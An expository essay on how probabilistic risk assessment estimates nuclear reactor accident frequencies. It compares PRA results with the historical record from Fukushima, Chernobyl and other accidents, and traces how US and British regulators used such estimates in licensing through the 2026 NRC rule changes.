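Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, uses the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi to show how assuming independent failures can greatly understate risk. The site had 13 generators, and the tsunami disabled all but one. If each had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year and they failed independently, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. No careful analyst would have used that figure, because PRAs allow for common-cause failures. But those allowances are usually based on records of faulty parts and poor maintenance, which are little help in estimating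 the effect of a wave that floods the whole site.

Before the Fukushima Daiichi accident, PRA had correctly identified station blackout as a path to core damage. Analysts had studied blackouts for decades, and in NUREG-1150 blackouts were the largest contributor to core damage from internal causes at Peach Bottom, which has a containment similar to Fukushima Daiichi's. But the Japanese studies had not estimated how often the sea would cause a blackout. According to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, the assessments that the government required from each plant covered only accidents that began inside the plant at full power.

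GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, had warned that PRAs would remain uncertain about outside events such as floods. In August 1984 a flood at Indian Point disabled all the emergency cooling water pumps because they stood in the same space. Devanney, a blogger who rejects PRA altogether, lists similar incidents at four other American plants between 1982 and 1985.

Many engineers would blame Fukushima on a failure to use PRA rather than on the method itself. The inquiries partly support this. In a 2013 talk to risk analysts, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2013) said most of the inquiries had blamed existing weaknesses in the defences against natural hazards, in regulation and in emergency planning. *A PRA Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* (Epstein, 2011) had already listed institutional failures as well as equipment failures. But a PRA that included tsunamis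 would still have needed a frequency for a 14-metre wave, and a few centuries of records give only a poor estimate of that.

The accident also exposed a problem with analysing one reactor at a time. Suppose a tsunami that melts all three cores on a site comes once in 1,000 years. A separate PRA for each reactor would correctly give that frequency, but an analyst who treated the three results as independent would expect all three cores to melt in the same year only once in a billion years. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, a 2021 paper, notes that most PRAs make a related assumption that initiating events occur independently of the state of the plant's protections. At Fukushima, the tsunami destroyed the generators just after the earthquake had made them necessary.

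By 2012 Japanese analysts were developing a method for assessing the risk from earthquakes and tsunamis that strike several reactors at once. The US NRC required plants to prepare for accidents at more than one reactor and for outside events worse than those in the design rules. *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016) presents the lessons about risk models and data that NRC staff drew from reviewing Fukushima.

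### One expected accident, and three or five observed

The world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012, according to the IAEA figures that Raju uses. Roughly 400 reactors have operated in a typical year since then, so the total is now about 20,000 reactor-years. The 1975 estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies about one core melt over that period.

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the probability of exactly k accidents when μ are expected follows the Poisson formula:

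P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

With μ = 1, the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + ½) = 0.08,

or 8 percent. The chance of five or more is about 0.4 percent. The next table gives the same calculation for two higher frequencies, the IAEA's target and the top of the 1975 team's uncertainty range.

| True frequency, per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
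|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 5 | 88% | 56% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if the data had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring under it. By that convention, they would not reject the 1975 estimate if Fukushima counts as one accident, but would reject it by a wide margin if Fukushima counts as three.

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each of the three reactors also contributed its operating years to the total. That is the right way to calculate an average rate, but the Poisson formula applies only to independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three. Counting Fukushima as one accident avoids this problem but means comparing a number of accidents with a prediction about individual reactors. A rough compromise is to convert core melts to accidents using the historical ratio of five damaged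 cores to three accidents. One expected core melt then corresponds to 0.6 expected accidents, and the chance of three or more accidents is about 2 percent.

That is fairly strong evidence that one in 20,000 was too optimistic for the world's reactors as a whole, but not that the error was huge. At one in 4,000, which was still within the 1975 range, a count of either three or five would be unsurprising.

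### Estimates from the accident record

Some researchers have estimated accident rates directly from history rather than from fault trees. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts core damage accidents, as does Raju. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) analyses the cost of incidents and accidents of all sizes, including those at fuel factories and waste sites.

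| Study | Data | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 core melts in 14,766 reactor-years, to the end of 2011 | 1 core melt in 3,700 reactor-years | 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted as three | 8 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, to the end of 2012 | 1 in 1,906 | about 1 in 970 to 1 in 3,700 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted as one | 6 accidents in the same period | 1 in 2,541 | about 1 in 1,170 to 1 in 5,400 |
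| Wheatley and colleagues | 216 events from 1952 to 2014, of which 104 cost at least $20 million | about 3 such events per 1,000 reactor-years | an even chance of one as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years |

The first three ranges are 95 percent ranges. Raju did not set out to estimate the true frequency, so the ranges in his rows come from applying his formula to his counts.

The lists of accidents differ as much as the methods. Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima once and include a 1967 accident at a British power reactor in Dumfries, which Raju leaves out. Raju includes two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, which the others leave out. About 50 kilograms of fuel melted at Saint-Laurent in 1969, and whether that belongs in the same category as Chernobyl depends on the question being asked. The IAEA publishes no full list that researchers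 could use to settle which accidents to count.

*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) forecasts about three core melts worldwide in 25 years, with a range of 0.8 to 7.7. No power reactor has melted since Fukushima, a gap of some 5,000 reactor-years. If the paper's rate of one melt in 3,700 reactor-years were right, a gap that long would have about a 1 in 4 chance of occurring, so it is weak evidence against that rate. Adding those years to the paper's data gives one melt in 5,000 reactor-years, with a range from about one in 2,000 to one in 18,000.

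Rose and Sweeting also looked for signs that operators learn from experience. Core melts were too few for this, so they used smaller incidents. In a list from the Guardian newspaper, the rate settled at about 1 per 1,000 reactor-years and showed no clear improvement. In Sovacool's longer list, it fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. That list includes 54 American accidents, compared with about 15 if the United States had the same rate as other countries. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or American sources reported more of them.

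Raju mainly wanted to test manufacturers' claims for new reactors. The French company Areva had estimated that its EPR design would suffer core damage about once in 1.4 million reactor-years. Raju started with no preference among possible frequencies and updated on the eight accidents. He found a probability of about 5 in a trillion trillion that the true frequency was as low as Areva's figure. When he allowed for safety improving by up to 50 times over the industry's history, the probability was still below one in a trillion.

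These tiny numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The calculation assumes that all the reactors share one accident frequency, or one smooth improvement, and none of the reactors that had accidents was an EPR. The result also depends heavily on the limit of 50. If the rate fell steadily by a factor of 50 and averaged one in 1,906, it would now be about one in 24,000, still nearly 60 times Areva's figure. Raju shows convincingly that past reactors were far less safe than the EPR's makers say theirs is, but Areva could accept that without contradicting its claim about the EPR.

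Wheatley and colleagues found that costly events had become less frequent, with a clear drop after Chernobyl. But the largest ones dominated the losses. In their 2015 analysis of 174 events, Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the total. They fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an event costing at least $20 million reaches a cost of x million dollars is

P(cost ≥ x) = (20 / x)^0.55.

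Each tenfold increase in cost therefore makes an event only about 3.5 times rarer. Because the exponent is below 1, the average cost is infinite unless the calculation includes a maximum. If Fukushima is the worst possible event, the average yearly loss is about $1.5 billion. If the worst possible event is ten times as costly, the average rises to $5.5 billion. In the 2015 version, they estimated a 50% chance of another event as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, using an even heavier tail for the worst events. With the formula above and the same event rate, that period would be about 85 years. They acknowledged "tremendous estimation uncertainty", which seems fair because the result depends on two or three disasters.

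Forecasts of accident costs cannot be converted into deaths or core melts. An accident can be expensive because it destroys a reactor or because a government evacuates a large area, and some costly events in the data did not involve a reactor at all. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, a 2012 paper, argues that the industry's methods underestimate the frequency of events costing more than a billion dollars by about a factor of 100. The error appears much smaller for core damage alone. The paper counts three to five such accidents, while a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year would predict about one.

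### Do old accidents describe present reactors?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejects estimating accident rates by dividing accidents by reactor-years. In a guide to accident statistics, its staff argue that this calculation makes sense only if the reactors are "exchangeable", meaning that they don't differ in any relevant way. The NRC says they do differ, because risk depends on the details of each plant and owners have made major improvements after accidents and probabilistic risk assessments.

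Apostolakis illustrated the point with the American presidency. Four presidents were assassinated between 1789 and 2000, which gives a yearly risk of 1.9 percent, about 48 times that of a firefighter. Nobody would use that number for a modern president, who has far better protection than Lincoln. He also asked his audience to imagine an astronaut about to fly after five similar missions, one of which had failed. The astronaut should care whether the failure came first, with four successes after it, or last.

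American water-cooled reactors of the current type have had one core damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years of operation. Treating all these reactors as alike, Apostolakis calculated an average frequency of about one in 3,800 per reactor-year, with a 90 percent range from one in 71,000 to one in 1,300. PRAs of 61 American reactors, mostly done after 2005, averaged one in 21,000. That average is inside his range, so the two estimates do not conflict. He preferred the PRA results because they reflect the plants as they are now.

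The reply is right about the oldest accidents, but it is a less convincing reason to set aside the whole record. A partial melt in a gas-cooled French reactor in 1969 is weak evidence about a modern American plant. But although engineers fix the weakness that caused the last accident, the next can have a different cause, as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima did. If every accident made the earlier record irrelevant, no number of accidents could be evidence against a PRA. Wheatley and colleagues point out that insurers' customers also learn from their losses, yet insurers still find stable patterns in the claims.

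Differences between PRAs also come partly from the analysts. Lochbaum cites Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and the same owner. In the first studies, the estimated likelihood of an accident was 13 times as high at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. Later calculations reduced the ratio to two.

The NRC's staff also says that PRAs "do not make predictions". A model of two fair dice gives seven as the most likely total without predicting that the next roll will be seven. Similarly, a single accident does not prove that a PRA was wrong. But a thousand rolls could test the dice model, and 20,000 reactor-years provide a limited test of PRAs. The specialists' more useful defence, as Wheatley and colleagues report it, is that many PRAs covered only internal faults during normal operation. Anyone who compares such a PRA's total with history, or quotes it as the risk of a core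 melt, should first add the missing causes.

### What a clean record can show

Restricting the comparison to modern plants leaves very few accidents to count, and often none. If the true frequency is λ accidents per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no accident in n reactor-years is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3, so after n reactor-years without an accident, the 95 percent upper limit on the frequency is about 3/n.

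American reactors have run for roughly 4,600 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. The upper limit on the core-melt frequency is therefore about one in 1,500 reactor-years. The average PRA result of one in 21,000 reactor-years may well be right, but the record since 1979 would probably look the same if the true frequency were several times higher.

| Claimed frequency, per reactor-year | Accident-free reactor-years needed | Time needed with 400 reactors |
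|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 150 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 7,500 years |
| 1 in 1.4 million (Areva's EPR) | 4.2 million | about 10,500 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 7.5 million years |

In January 1974 Herbert Kouts, who headed the AEC's reactor safety division, told the Associated Press that preliminary results put the frequency of a major catastrophe at a given reactor at once in one billion to ten billion years (quoted in Devanney). No operating record could have supported that estimate, and none could confirm Sandia's figure of one in a billion for the Salem peak.

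Starting assumptions affect the estimate more when no events have occurred. American plants have had no large early release. For the 3,839 reactor-years in Apostolakis's data, the rule above gives an upper limit of about one in 1,300 per reactor-year. His Bayesian calculation from the same record gives a 95th percentile of about one in 8,000, presumably because it started from a distribution that already favoured low frequencies.

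Experience can refute a low estimate much faster than it can confirm one. Areva's figure implies only a 0.07 percent chance of a core damage accident in 1,000 reactor-years of EPR operation, so a single accident in that time would be strong evidence against the estimate.

### Near misses

Analysts can learn more from the record by studying precursors, which are events that would have damaged a core if something else had gone wrong. A precursor to the Three Mile Island accident occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same type of reactor. A relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as later happened at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse operators found the open valve in time to prevent core damage, and the reactor had been running at low power.

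Oak Ridge National Laboratory published the first large precursor study for the NRC in 1982, covering events at American reactors from 1969 to 1979. The laboratory estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure. The NRC has continued the work as its Accident Sequence Precursor program.

For each event, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a PRA model to calculate the probability that the core would then have been damaged. They add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. Because the result combines a record of partial failures with a theoretical estimate of the remaining steps to core damage, it tests only part of the PRA.

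The sum can also be too high. Take a fleet of plants like the earlier example with two diesel generators and some shared failures, where the true core damage frequency was 4.1 per million reactor-years. In 1,000 reactor-years the fleet loses grid power 30 times, and in one of those cases a diesel fails. Each of the 29 ordinary losses has a core damage probability of 0.000136. With one diesel already broken, the probability is 0.0068. The total is

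29 × 0.000136 + 0.0068 = 0.0107,

or about 11 per million reactor-years, more than twice the true value. The method counts every failure that occurred as certain but still allows for the possibility that each success might have been a failure.

Precursors are more reliable for finding weaknesses and following trends. In June 1985, Davis-Besse lost all water supply to its steam generators after 12 equipment failures and one operator error. Devanney complains that the NRC's diagram of the event reduced the 12 failures to three and left out the operator, who had pressed the wrong pair of poorly marked buttons. A risk model may reasonably group failures that disable the same system, but a plant needs the detail about the buttons to prevent a repeat.

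Fukushima Daini, a few miles south of Daiichi, was a near miss in 2011. The same tsunami knocked out most of its cooling, but one power line survived and workers restored the pumps before any core was damaged. A count of core melts does not distinguish Daini from a plant that operated normally that day.

### Deaths from radiation and from leaving home

Chernobyl released about half the iodine and perhaps a third of the cesium in its core, which makes it the only real accident comparable to the SST1 release behind the Salem figure. Two workers died within hours of the explosion, and another 28 workers and firefighters died of radiation injuries within four months. Doctors found no acute radiation sickness among the public, although Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000, was about three kilometres away. The fire carried much of the material high into the air, and the densest part of the early plume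 missed the town.

This is consistent with the 1982 calculations. NRC staff had estimated that an SST1 release had only about a 1 in 10 chance of causing any early deaths among the public, so the most likely number was zero. One accident is also weak evidence about the peak of 100,000 deaths, which required very rare weather. Fukushima caused no early radiation deaths either. Its reactors released roughly 1 to 3 percent of their cesium, close to the largest release in SOARCA, and the wind carried most of the material out to sea.

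Estimates of cancer deaths from Chernobyl depend on who is included. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated about 16,000 across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. The 1982 averages for an SST1 release ran from 230 to 8,100, depending on the site. All of these numbers come from multiplying doses by an assumed risk, so their similar size doesn't confirm the 1982 predictions.

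Thyroid cancer is an exception because doctors could see the increase. Children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, and the disease is normally rare at that age. According to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, a United Nations scientific committee found in 2018 that about 20,000 people who were under 18 at the time of the accident developed thyroid cancer between 1991 and 2015. The committee attributed about 5,000 of those cases to the radiation. Most patients survive this cancer, so the number of deaths is much lower.

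At Fukushima, the evacuation killed more people than radiation is likely to. Wheatley and colleagues give an early count of at least 573 deaths, many of them elderly people evacuated from hospitals and care homes. Fukushima Prefecture's official count of disaster-related deaths has since passed 2,300, but it also includes people who lost their homes to the earthquake and tsunami. Bier, Corradini and colleagues (2014), in *Development of an Updated Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety*, cite an estimate that deaths from the evacuation will exceed the eventual cancer deaths. Two years after the accident, about 150,000 people still could not go home.

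CRAC2 and MACCS would not have counted any of these people. In the models, moving more people away from the plume can only reduce the death toll. A real evacuation has its own risks, and it may be more dangerous than staying for people who would have received a low dose.

Bier and colleagues calculated how many people would have to move after accidents like those in SOARCA, in which early radiation deaths were essentially zero. They used five American sites, 24 dates with recorded weather, and the federal guideline of 2 rem in the first year. At a site on the eastern seashore, a blackout with a ruptured steam generator tube would displace 300,000 to a million people in most weather, and more than a million in a quarter of the cases. At a southern inland site, even the worst accident they studied would usually displace fewer than 100 people.

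Dividing the early count of 573 deaths by the 150,000 long-term evacuees gives about four deaths per 1,000 people. At that rate, relocating a million people would kill nearly 4,000. Bier and colleagues did not make this calculation, and the rate would be lower if hospitals had time to prepare. Still, the calculation suggests that an accident with no early radiation deaths could kill thousands of people within a few years, and that the decision to evacuate could affect the death toll more than the radiation dose does.

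## 1986 to 2026: how risk estimates are used to license reactors

In August 1986, three months after Chernobyl, the NRC issued the final version of its safety goals for nuclear plants, which it had introduced on a trial basis in 1983. The goals set numerical objectives for how small the risk of dying from radiation should be. They exclude deaths caused by evacuation and do not limit how many people one accident may kill.

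### The 1986 safety goals

The idea came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that reviews reactor safety for the NRC. The committee recommended numerical goals in May 1979, weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, and drafted a trial set in 1980, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

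The final policy has two goals in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives serve as the test:

- For an average person living within one mile of the site boundary, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
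- For people living within ten miles, the risk of cancer death from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of cancer death from all other causes.

Analysts convert these percentages into frequencies using national death rates. In round numbers, 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year and 2 in 1,000 die of cancer, so the objectives become

0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005 early deaths per person per year, or one in 2 million

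0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002 cancer deaths per person per year, or one in 500,000.

An earlier version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. The ten-mile version is stricter because doses are highest near the plant, and including people farther away would lower the average.

### No limit on total deaths

Suppose an accident that would kill everyone within 25 miles of a plant is expected once in 2 million years. Each person there has a yearly risk of one in 2 million, which just meets the objective for early deaths. The result is the same whether 1,000 people or a million live within 25 miles, although the expected deaths per year are 0.0005 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The test also leaves out anyone who lives more than a mile from the site, so early deaths in Wilmington would not affect Salem's result.

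In 1985 the ACRS called the cancer objective "not a societal risk goal but an individual risk goal". Its own 1980 proposal had included limits on total deaths, with a target of 0.4 early deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, about what a large reactor generates in a year. The proposal also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths, and one that killed 100,000 would count as a million.

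Even this rule would have allowed the Salem peak. At Sandia's frequency of one in a billion per year, a million weighted deaths average 0.001 a year, far below the target of 0.4. The peak alone would exceed the target only if it happened more often than once in 2.5 million years. A target like this mainly restricts accidents that are less extreme but much more frequent.

The goals also leave out damage to land. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that they do not address the environment or the protection of workers. Its staff proposed adding a sentence about the environment, but in 2001 the commissioners declined to revise the policy. After Fukushima, a majority of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted the agency to explore changes to how it treats economic damage, but in 2013 the commissioners chose only to update their cost-benefit guidance. An accident that displaced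 150,000 people but killed no one by radiation would pass the test for early deaths.

### Working targets for core damage and large early releases

Checking a plant against the health objectives requires a Level 3 PRA, which few plants have. The NRC therefore uses two substitutes that an analyst can calculate without modelling the surrounding population. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release less than once in 100,000. A large early release is one that happens before people nearby have evacuated effectively, so some of them might die early.

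The 1986 policy had suggested a different target, one large release per million reactor-years, without defining "large". The staff tried for years to define the term, but gave up in 1993 after concluding that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

The present target for early releases fits the objective for early deaths much more closely. At one release in 100,000 reactor-years, a plant meets the objective if the average person within a mile has no more than a 5 percent chance of dying early when a release happens:

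0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005.

If the plume killed everyone in one of the 16 sectors around the plant and nobody else, the average chance of death would be about 6 percent, slightly too high. A partial evacuation would bring it below 5 percent.

The core damage target is numerically looser than the cancer risk objective but harder to meet. A plant with one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years would still meet the cancer risk objective if each accident gave people within ten miles a 2 percent chance of dying of cancer. SOARCA's estimate of that chance was about 1 in 10,000, or 200 times lower. The NRC also had reasons besides health to prevent core damage, noting in 1986 that severe core damage accidents can erode public confidence in the safety of nuclear power.

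The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* gives the spread of estimates for 61 American reactors, as compiled in 2016:

| Per million reactor-years | Target | Lowest estimate | Mean | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 100 | about 4 | about 50 | about 100 |
| Large early release | 10 | about 0.08 | about 4 | about 30 |

The highest core damage estimate is 25 times the lowest, and the highest estimate for large early releases is nearly 400 times the lowest. The estimates vary partly because plants differ and partly because the analyses covered different accidents. Most included earthquakes and other outside events, but a minority covered only accidents that begin inside the plant, so a low estimate may mean that the plant is safer or that the analysis left out some accidents.

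### Approving a change to a plant

In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed. It wanted to remove costly requirements that did little for safety, and to support new ones where the analysis revealed a weakness. In this approach, which the agency calls "risk-informed", PRA complements the older engineering rules but does not replace them.

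Its main guide for plant owners is Regulatory Guide 1.174, which dates from 1998. An owner who wants to change the terms of a licence calculates how much the change would raise the core damage frequency:

| Increase, per million reactor-years | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Accepts the increase, unless the plant's total may be well above 100 |
| 1 to 10 | Considers the change if the plant's total is below 100 |
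| More than 10 | Does not normally consider the change |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower throughout.

Take the illustrative plant with two diesel generators, where losing grid power leads to 4.1 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. Its owner has always overhauled the diesels with the reactor shut down, and now wants to take each one out of service for two weeks a year while the reactor runs. With one diesel missing, the frequency is 60 per million. That condition would last 28 days a year, so the yearly average would rise by

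(60 − 4.1) × 28/365 = 4.3 per million reactor-years.

If other accidents bring the plant's total to 50 per million, the NRC would consider the request. A companion guide also limits the risk of each overhaul. Two weeks with one diesel generator adds about 2.1 in a million to the chance of core damage, and the guide treats an addition as small only if it is below one in a million.

The owner could rent a portable generator for those weeks. If it fails 20 percent of the time, the frequency during an overhaul falls from 60 to 12 per million. The yearly increase is then 0.6 per million and each overhaul adds 0.3 in a million, so both are within the strictest limits. This assumes that whatever disables the remaining diesel, such as a flood, does not also disable the rented one.

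Ten changes that each add 0.9 per million would together add 9 per million, so the guide tells owners to track their cumulative effect.

PRA also limits what the NRC can demand from owners. To impose a new requirement beyond what it considers adequate protection, the agency must usually show a substantial safety benefit that justifies the cost. Under its guidelines, a reduction of 100 core damage accidents per million reactor-years counts as clearly substantial. The average plant's total is 50, so eliminating every core damage accident there would still fall short. Smaller reductions can still qualify, but the NRC must screen them further, partly by how likely the containment is to fail early.

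### Peer review and layers of protection

An owner who relies on a PRA must show that it is good enough for the purpose. Engineers from outside the plant check it against a standard published by two American engineering societies and list its shortcomings. This review catches missing data and faulty logic. However, the standard leaves analysts some freedom in how they build their models, and the NRC warns that an assumption or simplification may influence the results. Reviewers trained in the same methods as the analysts may also overlook the same accidents.

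This is one reason the agency keeps its older requirements for safety margins and successive layers of protection. In 1990 the commissioners said PRA results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, even a change that adds almost no calculated risk must preserve those margins and layers.

If analysts overlook a cause of core damage, a containment can limit how far the true frequency of large releases exceeds the calculated one. For example, two designs might each have a calculated frequency of one large release per million reactor-years. One has no containment and suffers core damage once in a million reactor-years. The other suffers core damage ten times as often, but its containment fails in only a tenth of those accidents. If the analysts have overlooked a cause of core damage with a frequency of 100 per million reactor-years, the true frequency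 of large releases is 101 per million for the first design and 11 per million for the second. The ACRS made a similar argument in 1980 when it proposed separate limits on core melts and on releases after a melt. It doubted that anyone could demonstrate a very low melt frequency, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. But a containment gives much less protection if the overlooked cause, such as a very strong earthquake, also breaks the containment.

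### Britain's limit for accidents that kill 100 people

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets a target for accidents that would kill 100 or more people, including later cancer deaths. The combined frequency of such accidents at a site has an upper level of once in 100,000 years and an objective of once in 10 million years. Neither is a legal limit in itself. The law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors use the two levels to judge how hard to press operators for further reductions.

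The 1982 averages for a standard reactor at Indian Point would have failed this test. The two largest releases would each have caused well over 100 cancer deaths on average, and their combined frequency was about 30 per million reactor-years, three times the British upper level and 300 times the objective. The result would be lower with the smaller releases that analysts now expect.

The British test is sensitive to small doses. At 500 cancer deaths per million person-rem, 100 deaths correspond to 200,000 person-rem, or a tenth of a rem to each of two million people. The test therefore protects large populations, including people far from the plant. Its weakness is that it treats an accident with 100 deaths the same as one with 100,000. Britain also has targets for the risk to an individual, which protect the few people living near a remote plant.

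### Sorting accidents for new designs

The core damage target does not suit every new reactor. In some molten salt designs the fuel is already liquid, so "melting" has no clear meaning. In 2019 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, published a method that uses radiation dose instead, and the NRC endorsed it with some clarifications in 2020.

The designer groups similar accident sequences into families and estimates a frequency and a dose for each. The dose is what a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days. A frequency-consequence target, which is a line on a graph, then shows how large a dose is tolerable at each frequency:

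| Type of event | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated events | more than 1 in 100 | 0.1 rem for the most frequent, rising to 1 rem |
| Design-basis events | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 rem, rising to 25 rem |
| Beyond-design-basis events | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million | 25 rem, rising to 750 rem |

This line is a new version of Farmer's 1967 limit line. From 25 to 750 rem, a dose ten times larger must be about 36 times rarer, while Farmer's slope required a factor of 32. The new version fixes both weaknesses of the original by measuring dose instead of curies and by requiring the designer to add up the risk from all the families and compare the total with the safety goals of one in 2 million and one in 500,000. The NRC cautions that the line is a guide to what matters in a design, not a legal limit.

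The same graph determines how carefully the owner must build and maintain each piece of equipment. Suppose a coolant leak happens once in 100 years. If a passive cooling system works, nobody at the boundary receives more than 0.1 rem. If it fails, the dose is 100 rem, and the target for that dose is at most about one accident in 87,000 years. A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 narrowly meets the target, with one such accident in 100,000 years, but 1 in 100 gives one in 10,000 years, nearly nine times the target frequency. Because meeting the target depends on this system, the designer classifies it as safety-related and has to justify its reliability. Less important equipment may need only some special treatment or none.

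But a new design may have no record to support a probability of 1 in 1,000. To be 95 percent confident of it from tests alone, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Southern Company's *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (2019), a companion report on PRA, recommends starting the analysis early in the design and adding detail as the design matures. Reviewers from a risk institute founded by John Garrick, who had defined risk with Kaplan in 1981, noted that gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors already had a long history of PRA, while PRA for other designs was only beginning. Garrick advised designers not to put off analyzing outside hazards, to quantify uncertainty fully and to learn from Fukushima.

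### Part 53

The NRC affirmed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, on 25 March 2026. Applicants can choose it instead of the older Parts 50 and 52, which the agency wrote with large water-cooled reactors in mind. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, the industry method described above influenced Part 53's standards.

Under the older rules, PRA mostly supplements other analyses. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026), a law firm's account of Part 53, describes it as central to the new rules. PRA results help decide which equipment is safety-related and how much emergency planning and security a plant needs. The NRC expects the analysis to cover faults inside the plant, outside hazards, accidents involving several reactor modules, and risks specific to new fuels and coolants. Most Japanese assessments before Fukushima would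 have failed to meet the expectations for outside hazards and multi-module accidents.

Applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and the levels they intend to meet, and justify both to the NRC. They could propose the 1986 safety goals, as the industry method does. The levels apply to the design and its safety programmes, so an owner does not break the rules whenever a repair temporarily raises the risk. Letting applicants choose makes sense for reactors that differ so much from one another, but NRC staff must then judge the proposed measures and levels as well as the risk estimate.

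The NRC finished the Part 53 rule more than a year before its deadline, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, called it "a historic milestone" in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a final rule published on 15 April, has already amended Part 53 along with the older parts.

### The other rules of 2026

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page rule with 17 sets of changes to how it licenses reactors. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the rule would offer more risk-based alternatives to fixed requirements, make it harder for the NRC to order design changes during construction, and focus safety analysis on "credible, realistic risks". Nieh said in July that the commissioners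 would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The word "credible" raises the same problem Farmer did in 1967, which is that somebody has to decide which accidents are too unlikely to design for. Before 2011, Japanese regulators and plant owners would probably have put a 14-metre tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in that category. A numerical cutoff would be clearer, but analysts would still have to estimate the frequency of each accident near it.

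A separate proposal, Part 57, covers microreactors and other small designs. According to the National Law Review, a reactor would qualify if it held no more than 10 metric tons of fuel and if an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem. The NRC could issue an operating licence for a qualifying reactor within 6 to 12 months of accepting the application, and would not define an emergency planning zone. The public comment period closed on 15 June 2026.

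An applicant could meet the 1 rem limit by analysing a "maximum hypothetical accident" with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. This needs no accident frequencies, so it avoids the most doubtful part of a PRA. At 500 cancer deaths per million person-rem, a dose of 1 rem carries about a 1 in 2,000 risk of fatal cancer and no risk of early death. The applicant could instead analyse a "maximum credible accident", leaving out assumptions it considers physically unrealistic or too pessimistic. The protection then depends on whether the NRC agrees with the applicant about what is realistic.

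On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that narrows the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The Vanguard (2026) reports that the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and on reviews the law requires. It would no longer have to review licence renewals or report every three years on the agency's safety research. It would also lose its power to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule sets a minimum of seven members, compared with nine over the past year. It takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

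### The dispute over the reforms

The NRC argues that its old rules make developers of unfamiliar reactors ask for one exemption after another, which is slow and unpredictable. It also says many requirements add cost without improving safety. During construction of two new reactors at Vogtle, for example, the owner needed approval for design changes that may not have mattered to safety. Nieh emphasises that the new licensing paths are optional. The new designs also have estimated risks at least ten times lower than those of existing plants.

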